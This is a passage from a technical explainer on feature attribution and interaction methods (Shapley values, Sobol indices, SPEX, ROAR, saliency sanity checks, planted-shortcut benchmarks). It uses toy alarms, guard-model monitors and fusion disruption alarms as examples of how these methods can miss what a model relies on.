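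Both methods are working correctly. They divide up the change in output from the baseline, and there is no change to divide because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input being explained. The zeros are not evidence that the alarm does not depend on the valves. Averaging over all four valve combinations as baselines helps somewhat, giving each valve a Shapley value of −1/4, but this is still small for an input that can flip the alarm by itself.

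Comparing all four outputs reveals the dependence:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2

Opening either valve alone adds 1 to the score, so without an interaction, opening both would add 2. Opening both actually adds 0, and the difference of −2 is the *interaction term*.

### First-order and total Sobol indices

Sobol indices, which Miao and Matveev applied to their diabetes network, come in two kinds. The *first-order index* of an input is the share of the output's variance that it explains alone:

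S_i = Var( E[f | x_i] ) / Var(f)

To calculate the index for valve a, we average the score over b for each setting of a, then measure how much that average changes with a. The average is 1/2 whether a is open or closed, so the index is 0.

The *total index* includes the input's interactions with all the others:

T_i = E[ Var(f | all inputs except x_i) ] / Var(f)

To find the total index of a, we hold b fixed and let only a vary. The score is then 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so its variance is 1/4. The variance of f over all four combinations is also 1/4, so the total index of a is 1. The total indices of a and b add up to 2 because each includes the same interaction.

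| Summary | Value for each valve |
|---|---|
| Average derivative | 0 |
| Average size of the derivative | 1 |
| Shapley value at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | 0 |
| First-order Sobol index | 0 |
| Total Sobol index | 1 |

The summaries that miss the dependence let positive and negative effects cancel before measuring their size. The others measure the size of each effect first, but their scores can be large with or without an interaction. For example, the average size of the derivative is also 1 for each input of f = a + b, which has no interaction. Comparing the two Sobol indices does distinguish these functions, because an input's total index exceeds its first-order index only if it interacts with another input.

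The toy monitor is less extreme. If its eight combinations of features are equally common, the first-order indices are 0.60 for the request and about 0.07 each for the keyword and the tag. The total indices are 0.80 for the request and about 0.27 each for the other two. The first-order indices add up to 0.73, so interactions account for the remaining 27% of the variance. Dividing the variance this way assumes that the inputs are independent.

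Estimating both indices for every input takes about N(n + 2) runs of the monitor, where n is the number of inputs and N is the number of sampled cases. With N = 1,000, that is 10,000 runs for the eight channels of the EXL-50U alarm and 162,000 for its 160 separate readings. Finding out which inputs interact takes much more work.

### Scores for groups of inputs

An *interaction index* gives a score to a group of inputs. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, describe a general form that covers most of the indices in use. As with Shapley values, v(T) is the score when only the inputs in T have their actual values. For a group S, and a set T of inputs outside it, calculate

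Δ_S(T) = Σ_L (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(T with L added)

where L runs over all subsets of S, including the empty one. For a pair, this is the same four-term sum as for the valves. The index is a weighted average of Δ_S(T) over every possible T. The Banzhaf interaction index weights every T equally, and the Shapley interaction index uses weights that depend on how many inputs T contains.

In the toy monitor, with all three features present and an all-zero baseline, both indices are −1/2 for the keyword and tag and +1/2 for the keyword and request. The negative score reflects redundancy, since either the keyword or the tag is enough. The keyword has no effect without a request, which makes their score positive. A negative score does not always mean redundancy, though, because the valves also have a negative interaction and they cancel rather than duplicate each other.

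Exact interaction indices, like exact Shapley values, require the score for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n inputs, which is about 10³⁰ subsets for a 100-token prompt. There are still about 79 million subsets if we consider only those with up to five tokens. Interaction methods available before 2025 could therefore handle only about 20 inputs.

### The impossibility theorems

Exclusive-or might look like a rare exception. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that attribution scores can fail far more generally. Their theorems apply to methods with two properties:

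- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score is the score it would get for its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorems also need two assumptions about the setting. First, the input in question can take a continuous range of values around its present one, and the baseline includes values outside that range. Second, for any local behaviour a user might ask about, the class of possible models includes models that behave that way near the present value and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption.

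Suppose a user wants to know whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the alarm score, and has only the attribution scores to go on. Let *specificity* be the user's chance of answering correctly when the truth is "raise", taking the worst case over all such models, and let *sensitivity* be the same for "lower". Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gets 0.5 on both, which meets this limit, so in the worst case the attribution scores are no better than guessing. The result holds for any two local behaviours, including "the output changes" and "the output stays the same".

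An alarm with one sensor shows why. Suppose the baseline reading is 0 and the present reading is 1. Completeness then requires the sensor's attribution to be f(1) − f(0), where f is the alarm's score. Two alarms can both score 0.5 at each reading, even though one's score is rising as the reading passes 1 and the other's is falling. Both attributions are 0, so they can't distinguish the alarms. We could also give either alarm any other attribution by changing its score near 0, without altering how it behaves near 1. Linearity extends the argument to alarms with many inputs, because if an alarm uses only one of them, that input must get the same attribution as it would in a single-sensor alarm.

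This counterexample contains no interactions. A single curved response is enough to make an attribution an unreliable guide to the effect of a small change, so checking a monitor for interactions wouldn't make its attributions safe to use for predicting that effect.

The theorem concerns the worst model in a very large class, and trained networks may not be as bad. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images. They asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by varying the feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and running the network.

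SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to outputs near the input being explained) did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing. The experiments support the view that the theorem matters in practice, though the questions were about local changes, which favour local methods.

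Other impossibility results have different causes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs cannot represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that scores for groups can. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when inputs are collinear, like the two agreeing sensors, and equally good models can rely on different ones, no ranking of the inputs can be faithful to each model, stable across them and complete.

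### Asking the monitor directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' result does not rule out every method. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change, and all the usual methods work for linear models. More generally, a developer can state the question precisely and test it by running the model. For the valve alarm, two runs with b held open are enough to show that a matters.

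A continuous input has too many values to try them all, but random sampling can still detect reliance. Suppose the output cannot change by more than L for each unit of change in the input, and we want to detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ. For a test with n random values of the input, Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance of detecting the effect as

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never reports an effect that isn't there. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five values give a chance of about 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

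### Finding a few strong interactions

Searching every subset would be unnecessary if only a few interactions had much effect. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) make this assumption, called *sparsity*, in *SPEX* and use it to find interactions among about 1,000 inputs. One of their examples is the film review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-input methods give "never" and "fails" each a positive score, whereas SPEX identifies the pair as a double negative.

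SPEX masks different sets of words, runs the model each time, and describes the outputs with a Fourier transform. If v(S) is the output when only the words in S remain, the transform gives every group T a coefficient F(T) such that

v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|T ∩ S| × F(T)

The sign depends on whether S contains an even or odd number of words from T. Exclusive-or has only two non-zero coefficients, 1/2 for the empty group and −1/2 for the pair {a, b}. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the interaction term, −2.

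The search for the large coefficients has three stages:

1. SPEX runs the model on a structured set of 256 masks. The results give 256 sums, and each Fourier coefficient contributes to exactly one of them. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the runs after switching chosen words between masked and unmasked. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if its group contains an odd number of the switched words. The pattern of signs identifies the group, and an error-correcting code, like those used in communications, copes with noise.
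3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found, which leaves other large coefficients alone in their sums, and continues until it finds no more.

Kang and colleagues use three independent sets of sums, which take about 20,000 runs in total for 100 inputs. The total grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so 1,000 inputs need about 1.5 times as many runs.

They measured faithfulness by how well the recovered coefficients predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks:

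R² = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (squared variation of the output around its average)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than always predicting the average. On long texts, SPEX reconstructed outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score inputs separately. In a question-answering test with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

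Another test used a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction combining those two words with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

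A uniformly random mask hides about half the words, so R² mostly measures how well the surrogate predicts the model's output on heavily blanked text. Developers investigating a guard model usually want to know the effect of small, natural edits, which the surrogate may predict less well. Kang and colleagues also tested the effect of masking only the most influential words, and SPEX again outperformed single-input methods on long texts.

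#### Fewer runs with ProxySPEX

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using the observation that when a group of inputs interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. If three words interact, for example, pairs of those words tend to matter as well. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removing one input from a strong interaction left a group that was also among the strongest over 80% of the time.

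ProxySPEX first runs the language model on inputs with random parts masked. It then trains boosted decision trees, a set of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the model's outputs. It calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. In two tasks, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the full set. Butler and colleagues tested the method on reviews and passages of 256 to 512 words, articles of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 parts. ProxySPEX's faithfulness was about 15% to 25% higher than that of the lasso, which fits one weight per input.

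ProxySPEX handles exclusive-or poorly, even though exclusive-or is ideal for SPEX. A decision tree chooses one input at a time to split the data, and splitting on either valve alone doesn't help predict the alarm. With hundreds of other inputs, the tree is unlikely to split on a valve first. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse on sparse functions that lack the smaller interactions. ProxySPEX could therefore miss a hidden exclusive-or rule in a monitor, so R² is worth checking before trusting the result.

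#### Later work on sparse interactions

Thies and colleagues' method, ProxySHAP, also fits trees but calculates their interaction indices much faster, which allows deeper trees. It can then estimate and correct for what the trees missed. Thies and colleagues report lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 data sets. The correction can make the estimates worse for large groups, because its noise may grow with n^(k − 1), where n is the number of inputs and k is the group size. They recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. On a 300-word prompt, n^(k − 1) is 300 for pairs but 90,000 for groups of three, so the correction for groups of three would need far more than 90,000 runs.

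Two other papers give further evidence that language models' interactions are sparse. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced the model's output on every masked version of the input. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports a similarly close match. These results cover only the inputs tested, so a guard model's interactions may not be sparse on a prompt written to defeat it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity.

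The number of terms also depends on the mathematical description. The toy monitor can be written with three terms, as kr + tr − ktr, but all eight of its Fourier coefficients are non-zero. Descriptions like the first, built from features that occur together, use the *Möbius transform*. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) cites a fast algorithm for this transform whose resource use grows with nK log n when only K interactions matter. Kang and colleagues found that the algorithm fails in practice because the transform amplifies noise, so they chose the Fourier version.

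The results can also be hard to use. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers struggle to interpret complex logical combinations of words, and that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of data sets. A list of 200 interactions may predict a monitor's output well without giving its developer a rule they can understand.

### Proving that an input has no effect

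Random queries can show that a monitor relies on an input, but they can't prove that it ignores one, because an untested value might still change the output. *Formal verification* tries to prove a property for every input in a region. For the valve alarm, this takes only four runs. For a neural network with continuous inputs, a solver can use the fact that each rectifier is either on or off and that the network is linear once all these states are known. But m undecided rectifiers allow up to 2^m combinations, and each additional layer adds more rectifiers.

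Faster methods calculate a range of possible values for each unit and pass the ranges from layer to layer. These ranges can be much too wide. In the second displacement network, two hidden units are identical and the output is their difference, so the output is always 0. If x lies between 0 and 1, each unit also lies between 0 and 1. Treating the units separately gives the output a range of −1 to 1, which is too wide to prove that the output does not depend on x. In deep transformers, such errors accumulate until the ranges are of little use.

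Another problem with text is that a developer can't define a region around a sentence the way they can around an image, by including all pictures whose pixels differ from the original by a small amount. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning even if every word is different.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid both problems by verifying only the last layer of a guard model. Like a linear probe, this layer turns a weighted sum of d activations, w·x + b, into a probability. They ran 10,000 prompts labelled as toxic through the model and drew a box around the resulting activations, after rotating the axes to make the box fit more tightly. If activation i lies between l_i and u_i in the box, the lowest possible sum is

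z_min = Σ_i min(w_i·l_i, w_i·u_i) + b

The sigmoid always rises with its input, so if z_min is above the alarm threshold, every point in the box triggers the alarm. The proof is exact and takes one pass through the d activations.

None of the three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, passed the test. Every configuration of boxes, including those with several smaller boxes, contained points that the classifier would label harmless. A single box around all the toxic prompts was bound to fail because some of those prompts already had scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. The worst corner of a box may also combine activation values that no text could produce.

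Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the activations and calculated the share of each distribution above the threshold. This share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised the share to 100% but reduced accuracy on 200 test prompts from 90% to 70.5%. These percentages come from the fitted distributions, except for the accuracy figures, and real toxic prompts may be distributed differently.

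Even a successful certificate would prove little about input features. It would show that any text whose activations fall inside the box triggers the alarm, but not which words put them there or whether a paraphrase's activations would stay inside. The proof leaves out all the layers that turn words into activations, where the words interact. Finding which activations the last layer relies on is easy and needs no solver, because it relies on every activation with a nonzero weight. Kezins and colleagues also cannot convert the failing points back into text, so a developer who learns that a box contains a gap still has to search for prompts that would exploit it.

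## Do these methods find the right features when the answer is known?

To check an attribution method, researchers need a network for which they already know at least part of the correct answer. Since 2018 they have created such cases by randomising a network's weights to see whether its explanations change, removing the top-ranked inputs and retraining, generating data from a rule they wrote, and planting a shortcut in the training data.

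### Randomising the weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its explanations should differ from those of a trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test methods that produce heatmaps of the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values one layer at a time, starting at the output. After each step, they recalculated the heatmap and compared it with the original. Their main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two heatmaps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

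The gradient changed as it should, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer to mark broad regions of the image. Guided backpropagation did not change, even when no trained weights were left. It calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each rectifier. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without a trained network.

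For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the rank correlation of their absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmaps after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by its distance from the baseline, so the shape of the input appears in the heatmap whatever the weights are.

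Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and the heatmaps from Integrated Gradients showed the digit's shape. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken either method's output for an explanation of a working classifier.

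Later tests mostly gave similar results. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation also kept the outline of a bird after several blocks of weights were randomized, while a modified version lost much of it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method that leaves the gradient unmodified responded to the random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on a transformer designed to show which patches of an image it uses. The heatmaps changed greatly, and the paper takes this as a sign that they show what the model uses.

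The randomisation test doesn't fully support that conclusion. It can rule out a method, but it can't show that one is right, because a method can respond to every change in the weights and still be wrong. Garson's formula, for example, uses only the weights, so randomising them would change its scores completely. Yet the formula gives the vertical displacement the same importance in a network that relies on it and in one that ignores it.

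### Removing the top-ranked inputs and retraining

A more demanding test is to delete the inputs that a method ranks highest and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. However, networks do badly on any image with large parts missing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network classified 76.68% of the test images correctly, but replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than lost information.

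They therefore proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a network and calculate a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels with the average colour, starting with the highest-ranked.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with different shares, training five networks each time.

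If the heatmaps are good, accuracy should fall faster than when pixels are removed at random. Hooker and colleagues first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

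The table gives the results on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed, where lower accuracy means a better ranking.

| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.41% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |

The three best-known methods did worse than random choice. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages noisy gradients, didn't help. Two variants did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

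A heatmap can describe the original network correctly and still score poorly on ROAR. As with the two agreeing sensors, the retrained network can use another input that carries the same information as the deleted one, so accuracy stays the same. In images, a network can often work out a missing pixel from its neighbours. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every input carrying the same information has been removed.

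A good ROAR score can also be misleading. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph at random. Retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28.2% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither method used any information about the network, so the test gives better scores to heatmaps that mark compact areas.

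Song and colleagues tested how much this matters by blurring existing heatmaps. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the network. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and it improved the score in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant that removes pixels differently. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own heatmaps raised their score.

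They also give an example with two inputs, where the label always equals x₁, and x₂ is irrelevant. Suppose a method ranks x₁ first for some networks and x₂ first for others, and someone overwrites every ranking with "x₁ first". The ROAR score improves, because removing x₁ always destroys the information about the label. But the ranking is now the same for every network, so we can't learn anything about a network from it.

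Hooker and colleagues observed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared appeared to remove whole objects from the photographs. Part of the two methods' large lead may therefore come from the shape of what they removed.

### Data from a known rule

Researchers can avoid these problems by writing the rule that produces the labels. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024) did this with five rules in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*. Each data set had 1,000 cases, half of them positive, and in the first four data sets every input was a random number between 0 and 1.

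- *Ring*: two inputs give the position of a point, and the case is positive if the point lies in a ring around the centre, | √((x₁ − 0.5)² + (x₂ − 0.5)²) − 0.35 | ≤ 0.1151.
- *Exclusive-or*: the case is positive if exactly one of two inputs is above 0.5.
- *Ring or exclusive-or*: there are four relevant inputs, and the case is positive if it meets either condition, with tighter limits.
- *Ring, exclusive-or or sum*: two more inputs make the case positive if their sum, plus some noise, is at least 1.4074.
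- *Causal graph*: seven inputs cause the label, directly or through other inputs, and many more are only correlated with it.

For the first four rules, they added irrelevant inputs in steps until there were 2,048 inputs in total. The standard network had two hidden layers of 16 units, and they stopped training it when the error on held-back cases stopped falling. They scored each method by the share of its top-ranked inputs that were relevant. If two inputs mattered, for example, they looked at the top two.

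The table gives these shares for some of the 21 methods on the first four rules, averaged over all sizes. Every method scored 100% at the smallest size because it had no irrelevant inputs. With that size included, choosing inputs at random would average about 18% on each of the first two rules, 20% on the third and 25% on the fourth.

| Method | Ring | Exclusive-or | Ring or exclusive-or | With sum | Causal graph |
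|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 31.8% | 57.6% | 34.6% | 53.9% | 14.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 30.3% | 56.8% | 34.2% | 53.6% | 14.3% |
| Sampled Shapley values | 33.3% | 55.3% | 32.9% | 52.8% | 14.3% |
| Permutation importance | 30.3% | 57.6% | 33.3% | 52.5% | 11.9% |
| LassoNet | 34.8% | 81.8% | 44.6% | 64.2% | 14.3% |
| Random forest | 100% | 54.5% | 88.8% | 85.3% | 21.4% |

The attribution methods did poorly, and on the exclusive-or problem most methods did much worse once there were 128 or more inputs. Passemiers and colleagues conclude that these methods are still far from reliable when a few interacting inputs are hidden among many irrelevant ones. That conclusion is fair for someone choosing inputs for a new model.

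It is less clear that the attributions were wrong about the networks. On the ring rule, every model except the random forest predicted at close to chance once there were more than 32 inputs. A network that hasn't learned the ring may not rely on the ring's inputs, so a low score for them could be correct. Such a network can easily rely on noise instead. The standard network fitted the labels of the 1,000 cases when it was trained without early stopping on nothing but 64 irrelevant inputs. The same problem appeared in 2008 with Romero and Sopena's spirals.

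The similarity of the methods' scores also suggests that the networks were the main cause. Permutation importance, the gradient and Shapley values work in quite different ways, so if one of them had failed on networks that had learned the rule, it should have scored lower than the others. But their scores on each rule were within a few percentage points of each other. Cancellation between cases also can't explain the low scores on exclusive-or, because Passemiers and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the importance scores.

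Tuning the networks didn't solve the problem. After a search of up to 12 hours per data set over the number of layers, the number of units and other settings, the prediction score was still only about 0.57 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on both the ring and exclusive-or data sets.

A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here 500), found both ring inputs at every size because each is informative alone. For example, a point near the edge of the square can't be in the ring. The forest did slightly worse than the gradient on exclusive-or, a known weak point of decision trees. LassoNet, which prunes inputs during training, found both exclusive-or inputs at every size up to 512, but it was hardly better than the attribution methods on the ring. The best method therefore depends on the kind of rule, and the developer of a monitor usually doesn't know the rule in advance.

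Random forests also ranked first on average across 11 real data sets, followed by LassoNet, but the methods differed little on most of the data sets. On the five data sets with the most irrelevant inputs, the researchers judged each method by training a random forest on the inputs that method chose, which may have favoured the random forest's own choices.

The study used small networks, so it shows how interactions and irrelevant inputs affect the methods but doesn't test the effect of depth. It also used only 1,000 cases with up to 2,048 inputs, so its data were much scarcer than the text used to train a language model. But scarce data can't fully explain the results, because the methods of the 1990s worked despite the noise inputs in the waveform experiment. Irrelevant inputs seem to harm the methods much more when the network must also learn a complicated rule.

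### Planted shortcuts in text

Researchers can remove the benchmark's main uncertainty, whether the network had learned the rule, by checking this before they test any attribution method. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) included this check in their experiments on text classifiers. They used two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. Classifying those comments is close to what a guard model does.

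They invented tokens that did not appear in the original texts, inserted them into copies of some texts, and labeled those copies by one of three rules. Under the first and simplest rule, a single token decides the label. Under the second, the token decides the label only if another inserted token is also present. Under the third, the order of two tokens decides the label. Adding the altered copies made each data set 20% larger. For the two rules that involve two tokens, they also inserted single tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that the label couldn't be inferred from one token alone.

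They then trained classifiers on the mixed data and tested them on new texts in which the shortcut determined every label. The classifiers, based on BERT and on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, scored at least 99.7%. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The planted tokens were therefore the only useful evidence of the label in those texts, and the classifiers trained on the mixed data had learned to use them. Their accuracy on the original test data fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have revealed the shortcut.

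Once they knew the right answer, Bastings and colleagues measured how many of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top, and how far down the ranking a developer would have to read to find them all. They compared the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LIME, most in several versions. Some of the most popular versions did badly even on simple shortcuts, and versions that earlier work had dismissed could outperform supposedly better ones.

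Settings that a developer might leave at their defaults had a large effect, such as the baseline, the way of combining a token's many gradient values into one score, and whether to explain the final probability or the logit it is computed from. The methods also disagreed with each other. When applied to a BERT classifier on one film review, gradient size gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, while gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, so a developer checking whether the classifier relied on actors' names could have found support for either answer.

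A developer could choose a method by repeating this experiment on a copy of a guard model, then use that method on the real one. The result would apply best to shortcuts like the planted ones. Bastings and colleagues studied only shortcuts made of particular words because highlighted tokens can show these directly. A long list of highlights is much harder to interpret if the shortcut is a grammatical pattern or the overlap between two sentences.

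### Confirming a suspected cue and discovering an unsuspected one

In the text experiments, the researchers knew which tokens to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would also help someone who didn't know what the shortcut was. They trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In each experiment, the shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background that they added to the training images of a single class.

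To confirm that a classifier relied on the cue, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They kept classifiers that switched more than 85% of the time as "spurious" models. For comparison, they used "normal" models that switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the cue. Their similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the averages for images that contained the tag.

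| Images and classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag whether the classifier relied on it or ignored it, and for the dogs the plain gradient marked it slightly more when the classifier ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of reliance unless the auditor knows what a normal model's heatmap looks like. Guided backpropagation gave the highest scores in both cases, possibly because it outlines conspicuous shapes whatever the network has learned. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

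Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw only the classifier's predictions, and the rest also saw one kind of explanation. The researchers told half the groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers for a classifier that relied on a shortcut.

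| Explanation | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people a little more cautious, but the only group that clearly rejected the classifier had both TCAV and a warning about what to look for. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined, so someone has to think of a shortcut before using TCAV to find it.

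*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. Like the earlier study, it compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut. This comparison is a reasonable way to test a method, but the auditor of a deployed monitor rarely has a second model known to be free of the shortcut.

Heatmaps are thus most dependable for confirming a cue that someone already suspects, but they are least needed there because the cue can be tested directly. Adebayo and colleagues established that their classifiers relied on the tag by adding it and counting the changed predictions. A developer who suspects that a guard model relies on a particular word can test it in the same way. Nobody can directly test a cue they don't suspect, and an automated search like UNMASK's can test only the patterns its language model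 proposes.

### Cues missing from the audited input

Finding the right feature is even harder when the monitor fails because that feature is absent. If a guard model relies on the word "bomb", it may pass a dangerous request that uses other words. A heatmap of that request can't highlight the missing word.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, demonstrated the problem using a classifier trained to tell sheep from cows. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of training images with sheep and left the test images unaltered. The classifier learned to use the square and often labelled sheep without one as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, which gave no hint of the cause. A different method might have highlighted the bottom right corner, but a developer would have seen only an ordinary part of the image there.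 A baseline containing the square would have shown the effect of its absence, but only someone who already suspected the square would choose that baseline.

Their solution is to look for the cue in the training images. For the misclassified image and for each training image, they calculate the gradient of the error with respect to the network's weights, which shows how training on that image would change the network. With g_test and g_train for these two gradients, the influence of a training image is

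S = (g_test · g_train) / (‖g_test‖ × ‖g_train‖)

A value near 1 means that training on either image would change the weights in almost the same direction. Bacha and George select the most influential training images and calculate how S changes with each of their pixels. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential images showed sheep with the red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square more than the animal.

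In a separate check on small photographs, they kept only the 20% of a training image's pixels that their method ranked highest and trained the network on it for one more step. This lowered the error on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The method therefore finds pixels that affect what the network learns about the test image. A developer needs the training data and a mistake to start from, so the method can't help find a shortcut that hasn't yet caused a visible mistake.

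## What happened when plasma disruption alarms moved from small to deep networks?

Each input to a disruption alarm comes from a separate instrument, and physicists know roughly what each instrument should show before a plasma fails. Researchers have analysed the inputs of both small and deep networks used as disruption alarms, so the two can be compared. *Predicting disruptive instabilities in controlled fusion plasmas through deep learning* (Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and Tang, 2019) puts the minimum useful warning for ITER, a large reactor under construction in France, at about 30 milliseconds. False alarms are also a problem because they waste experimental time.

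### The small JET networks

In *Disruption forecasting at JET using neural networks* (2004), Cannas, Fanni and colleagues trained networks on several diagnostic signals from two years of JET discharges. Using saliency analysis, they found that every chosen input contributed to the network's performance. The group's later alarm, described in *A prediction tool for real-time application in the disruption protection system at JET* (2007), used nine signals from 86 disruptive discharges.

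The 2004 result supported the engineers' choice of inputs. But a contribution to overall performance doesn't show which signal sets off a particular alarm, and the analysis covered only signals the engineers had already selected. On EXL-50U, for example, Zhou and colleagues left out three quantities because the control system couldn't yet supply them in real time:

- the safety factor q95, which describes how the magnetic field lines wind around the plasma near its edge
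- the internal inductance, which shows how far the current is concentrated in the centre
- the locked-mode signal, which detects a magnetic disturbance that has stopped rotating with the plasma

All three matter to alarms on other machines, but no analysis of the EXL-50U alarm could have ranked them.

### Retraining a recurrent network

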